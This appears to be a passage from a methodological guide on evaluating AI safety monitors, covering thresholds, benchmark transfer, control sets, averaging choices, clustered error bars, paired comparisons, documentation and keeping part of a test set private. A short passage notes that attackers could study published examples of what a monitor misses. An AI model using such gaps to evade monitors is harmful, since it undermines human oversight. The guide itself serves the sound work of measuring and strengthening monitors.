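Finding the best threshold requires labels. A known substitute that doesn't need them is to set the threshold at the average score of a batch of cases. For models that ranked reasonably well on MSSBench chat, this recovered a median of 65.9% of the possible gain when half of the scenes were unsafe, but only 30.8% when a tenth were. On VSCBench, it recovered 18.0% when half were unsafe and made the labels worse when a tenth were. The method flags roughly half of every batch, which suits a balanced benchmark. If 1% of 100,000 requests were harmful, reviewers would have about 50,000 flagged requests to read.

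A test of an assistant, as opposed to a monitor, has to score the model's answers, because rankings and labels don't show what a user would be told. When the two models in the table answered the requests for 150 pairs without a safety instruction, Qwen3.5-2B warned of a risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each. Both models explained shutter speeds to the person on the track.

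### Moving to another benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on a held-out domain by training them on VSCBench and testing them on MSSBench, then doing the reverse. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67. With the original threshold, one probe wrongly flagged 79.5% of the safe cases.

They next reset each threshold using safe cases from the new benchmark, which brought the false positive rate down to about 5%. But average recall was then only 6% to 14%, and even the best possible threshold hardly improved it. Moving a threshold can correct scores that are all too high, but not scores that put safe and unsafe cases in the wrong order.

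Zhang and colleagues compare this recall with 34% to 89% for probes trained and tested on the same benchmark. The upper end comes from the split that shared images between training and test. On new images, those probes had a recall of 30% to 41%, so the loss from changing benchmarks is smaller than the original comparison suggests, though still large. The probes may have relied on shortcuts, but the two benchmarks also contain different hazards, and the paper does not establish the cause of the loss.

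### The price of a control set

Every control makes the data less like real use. Barrios and Barrios had to discard 512 of 600 pairs to remove the size cue. Crossing scenes with requests produces combinations that few users would send, such as a standard request to describe a photograph of a railway track. A quarter of the records in the crossed set are unsafe and half of its images show a hazard, so scores on it can't predict precision or the number of false alarms in real traffic.

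Editing images can supply more pairs, but it also introduces new shortcuts. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) created 10,115 training pairs by editing an image and keeping the request the same. It made some safe images unsafe and some unsafe images safe, because editing only safe images would have left traces that marked the unsafe ones. This removes the cue completely only if the two directions are equally common and leave similar traces. If 70% of the edits went from safe to unsafe, the rule "edited means unsafe" would be right 70% of the time. Language models wrote the requests and chose the final labels by majority vote, so mistakes the models share could remain in the data.

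Removing a cue can also remove evidence that a monitor should use. Most harmful requests in the invented test set are harmful from their text alone, and a monitor should be able to catch them by reading it. The company should keep these requests in its natural and enriched sets and score the control set separately. It can start with the four guessing attempts and the search for shared images, which need only the data it already has, and then build controls for the shortcuts it finds.

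## Reporting the results and documenting the dataset

A company that scores every domain, label and stratum separately ends up with dozens of figures, but most readers want one. The company then has to average them, and the averaging method it chooses can change which monitor looks better.

### How the average changes the verdict

Suppose the company is choosing between two new monitors, X and Y, and tests both on the same 2,000 requests from three of its products.

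| Invented counts | Website | Phone app | Business product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, harmless requests in the test set | 100, 900 | 100, 500 | 200, 200 |
| Harmful requests that X, Y catch | 80, 95 | 80, 95 | 150, 190 |
| Harmless requests that X, Y wrongly flag | 8, 54 | 10, 30 | 10, 22 |
| Accuracy of X, Y | 97.2%, 94.1% | 95.0%, 94.2% | 85.0%, 92.0% |
| Share of real traffic | 70% | 25% | 5% |

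There are at least five ways to summarise these accuracies:

| Average | X | Y | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over items | 94.1% | 93.7% | This particular mix of 2,000 requests |
| Over classes | 87.9% | 94.2% | Harmful and harmless requests, weighted equally |
| Over domains | 92.4% | 93.4% | The three products, weighted equally |
| Weighted by real use | 98.4% | 93.8% | The share of real requests that the monitor judges correctly |
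| Worst domain | 85.0% | 92.0% | The product where the monitor does worst |

(The figures weighted by real use assume that 1% of requests are harmful in every product.)

X wins on the first and fourth averages, and Y wins on the other three. The average over items is not very useful here because it depends on how many requests the company happened to label from each product. Weighting by real use gives the best estimate of the total number of mistakes, but it counts a missed request about suicide the same as a false alarm. In 100,000 real requests, X would miss about 200 harmful ones and raise about 1,400 false alarms, while Y would miss 50 and raise about 6,200. Y is the better choice if one missed harmful request is worse for the company than about 32 false alarms. Readers will weigh misses against false alarms differently, so the company should publish the counts along with any average.

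Unequal groups can also distort an average less obviously, when some contribute more items than others. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a common flaw in medical image analysis, in which researchers average over all images even though the images come from several hospitals or some patients have more images than others. If one user sent 300 of the 2,000 requests, the average over all requests would partly measure how well a monitor handles that user. The company can average within each user first and then across users, but a user with one request then counts as much as a user with fifty.

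### Error bars for related items

Requests that share an image are not independent items, and neither are paraphrases of one prompt. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the invented test set use only 200 images, with five requests each, and the monitor misses all five requests for 20 of the images and none for the others. Recall is still 90%, and the usual formula gives a margin of ±1.9 percentage points. But the company has only 200 independent observations, one per image, so the correct margin is ±4.2 points.

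Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models, and much of the later work starts from that paper. A standard error measures how much a score would vary from one sample of items to another, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. The clustered version adds a term for related items:

clustered standard error² = usual standard error² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − average) × (*s*ⱼ − average)

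Here *s*ᵢ is the score of item *i*, 1 if correct and 0 if not. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster, such as two requests about one image. If a monitor tends to be right about both or wrong about both, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller calculated both versions for three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column below follows from the ratio between the two standard errors.

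| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

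DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score.

An evaluator can also resample the data many times and see how much the score varies, as long as each draw takes a whole cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by drawing each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons that uses only statistical routines that are decades old.

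In simulations with small test sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters was reliable at every sample size. This mainly limits Miller's advice to test sets with many clusters, which the formula depends on. A test set with 1,500 requests about 30 images is small in this sense because it has only 30 clusters. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval for F1, because F1 isn't an average of item scores and the usual formula doesn't apply.

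When a language model grades the answers, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions are another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology, so the correct margins of error were two to three times as wide. Adding items makes this problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that the choice of grader has shifted. Repeating part of the test with other graders and instructions shows how large the shift is.

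### Comparing two systems on the same items

Two systems tend to fail on the same difficult items, so much of the luck in choosing the items cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose an update to the company's monitor raises the number of harmful requests it catches from 900 to 915 out of 1,000:

| Invented counts | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 895 | 5 | 900 |
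| Old version misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A reader who knows only the two recall figures must allow a margin of ±2.5 points on the difference, so an improvement of 1.5 points could be chance. A paired comparison gives each request a value of 1 if only the new version catches it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the difference is then the standard deviation of these values divided by √*n*. Since only 25 requests have a value other than 0, the margin falls to ±1.0 point, and the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

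The paired comparison also needs the correction for clusters. If those 25 requests belonged to only five images, with the new version doing better on four and the old version on one, the margin would be ±2.2 points, so the evidence for an improvement would be weak.

Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two systems' scores, because readers can't work these out from two separate averages. Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent items needed is:

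*n* = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / δ²

In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9 and δ is three points, which requires 969 questions. Comparing monitors that rarely disagree requires fewer. With the variance in the table above, 1,000 harmful requests are enough to detect a difference of 1.4 points.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which adds random variation to the results. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used millions of answers to separate this variation from that due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with an average over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

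Whether to add repeated runs or more questions depends on whether results vary more between runs or between questions. NIST found that language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated answers to the same question on the fallacy task. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and extra questions would help more on the table task. Repeated runs add no information for a monitor that always gives the same request the same score.

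### What the documentation has to state

A reader with different users needs enough information to recalculate the result for them. Eight entries cover most of what matters:

| What to state | Invented example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Requests to three products, in any language, January to March | Check whether their own users belong to it |
| Sampling | 6,000 random requests from the logs, and 1,200 harmful ones from hired testers | See which scores describe real traffic |
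| Label shares | 1% harmful in the random part, 100% in the testers' part | Convert precision to their own prevalence |
| Strata and weights | Counts, results and share of traffic for each product | Reweight the results for their own mix |
| Annotators | Twelve contractors with training in the written policy, three per request in the testers' part | Judge whether their own reviewers would agree |
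| Known shortcuts | Image size predicts 58% of the labels | Ask for the score on items where the shortcut fails |
| Excluded cases | 100 requests that annotators found unclear, and all audio | Work out how much the exclusions could matter |
| Date and version | April, version 2.1 | See whether a model's training could have included the items |

Results for each stratum are particularly useful to a buyer, who can use them to estimate a monitor's error rate on its own traffic. Monitor X wrongly flags 1.4% of the company's harmless traffic, but a buyer with 80% of its traffic in a similar business product and 10% in each of the others can calculate from the first table that its own rate would be about 4.3%. Reporting the number of excluded requests also lets readers calculate how much the exclusions could have changed the result. If a monitor is 94% accurate on 2,000 requests after the company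 has dropped 100 unclear ones, its accuracy on all 2,100 is between 89.5% and 94.3%.

Barrios and Barrios's Benchmark Card covers shortcuts in more detail than this table does. For the rest, Bean and colleagues offer a checklist and suggest publishing it as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. The explanations help because a blank entry can mean either that a check was unnecessary or that nobody thought of it.

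### Reporting practice from 2024 to 2026

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good benchmark, based on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria cover design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two authors scored each of 24 benchmarks on every criterion, from 0 (absent) to 15 (fully met).

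The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design but 6.1 for implementation. Fourteen of the 24 had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy script for reproducing the published results. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Every criterion has equal weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as reporting uncertainty. The scores also don't show whether a benchmark measures the right thing, because Reuel, Hardy and colleagues left that judgment to experts in each field.

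The largest recent survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reporting is still poor. It covers about 102,000 published results for 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outside group, developers supplied none of these settings and outside groups supplied 16.6%.

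The median benchmark had documentation for three of the 28 expected fields, or 10.7%. This probably overstates the problem, because much of the information came from automatically generated summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Some of the missing details may well be in papers that the system didn't read.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check a score against a second source. In 94 of 181 groups of comparable results from several organisations, the results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, especially on small benchmarks.

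Official guidance is now appearing, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for comment in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start, and to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide is for people who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build one.

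### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose the company can pay for 12,000 judgements, or 200 hours at one minute each, and that 1% of its traffic is harmful. It could divide them like this:

| Part of the set (invented figures) | Items | Judgements | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural core, one judgement each | 6,000 | 6,000 | A false positive rate of 2%, to within 0.36 points, and a prevalence of 1%, to within 0.25 points |
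| Second opinions on core requests labelled harmful and on a sample of the rest | Up to 600 | 600 | How many core labels are wrong |
| Four rare strata of 300 harmful requests, three judgements each | 1,200 | 3,600 | A recall of 90% in each stratum, to within about 3.5 points |
| Control set of 300 matched pairs, three judgements per item | 600 | 1,800 | The share of pairs that the monitor gets right, to within 6 points |

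Using all 12,000 judgements on the core set would narrow the margin of error for the false positive rate only from 0.36 to 0.25 percentage points. It would also yield just 120 harmful requests, with perhaps one or two from each rare stratum.

The company can find the best use of its judgements by comparing small changes to the plan. Cutting the core set by 900 requests would free enough judgements for a fifth rare stratum, and would widen the margin for the false positive rate only from 0.36 to 0.39 percentage points. The company should keep moving judgements in this way until the core set becomes too small to answer its main question or no strata worth measuring remain. The plan assumes that the company already has the 1,200 harmful requests. If only half of the candidates for a stratum turn out to be harmful, that stratum will need twice as many judgements.

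### Refreshing the set and keeping part of it private

The parts of a test set need replacing at different times. The natural core becomes outdated as traffic changes, so the company could draw a new one every quarter. It should do so sooner if precision in a weekly check of flagged requests falls outside the range predicted from the test set. A rare stratum needs replacing when it is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best systems. This has probably happened once those systems make about as many mistakes as the stratum has wrong labels.

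Adding new items to a dataset makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Suppose last year's monitor caught 90% of the harmful requests in version 1 of the set, and this year's monitor catches 88% in version 2. If last year's monitor catches only 82% in version 2, the new monitor is six points better on the same items, even though its score is lower than last year's. The company should keep a working copy of at least one old monitor and run it on every new version of the set. It should also carry over some items unchanged and score them separately. If it only corrects labels, it can rescore saved outputs without rerunning the monitors.

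*BetterBench* recommends marking even small corrections with a version number and releasing large changes as a new version. Bean and colleagues ask builders who adapt an older dataset to report results on both versions. The International Network's guide requires the grading rules to stay the same in every comparison, but it allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

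Public test items become less useful as developers train on them, deliberately or not. Even developers who don't train on the items gradually choose methods that suit a popular test, which Bean and colleagues compare to reusing the same validation data. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. A safety monitor's test set also needs a private part because attackers could study published examples of what the monitor misses.

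Complete secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding faults. Barrios and Barrios could discover the image-size shortcut in MSSBench because the files were public. A good compromise is to divide the items at random into a public half and a private half, keeping related items together, and to compare the scores on each. If each half had 500 harmful requests, a gap between 96% recall on the public half and 90% on the private half would be larger than chance usually produces, and would suggest that the developers had used the public items.

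Developers can still learn from a private set if they test many versions on it and keep the best. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results has distorted comparisons on a popular leaderboard. The company should therefore limit the number of runs on the private half, log them all and publish the total.

### A checklist for reviewers

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
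|---|---|
| Population | The documentation doesn't state which users, products and dates the score covers |
| Sources | The same website, user or image occurs in both the training and test sets |
| Label shares | Precision or F1 appears without the share of positive items |
| Rare cases | The report claims "no misses" without the number of cases |
| Modalities | Nobody can tell whether the harm was in the text, the image or the combination |
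| Annotation | There are no agreement figures for the rare label |
| Shortcuts | A program that reads only file properties clearly beats the commonest label |
| Averages | Another reasonable average reverses the ranking, and the report gives only one |
| Uncertainty | The evaluator counted ten paraphrases of one request as ten independent items |
| Exclusions | The numbers of items collected, dropped and scored don't add up |
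| Versions | One ranking mixes scores from two versions, and no system ran on both |
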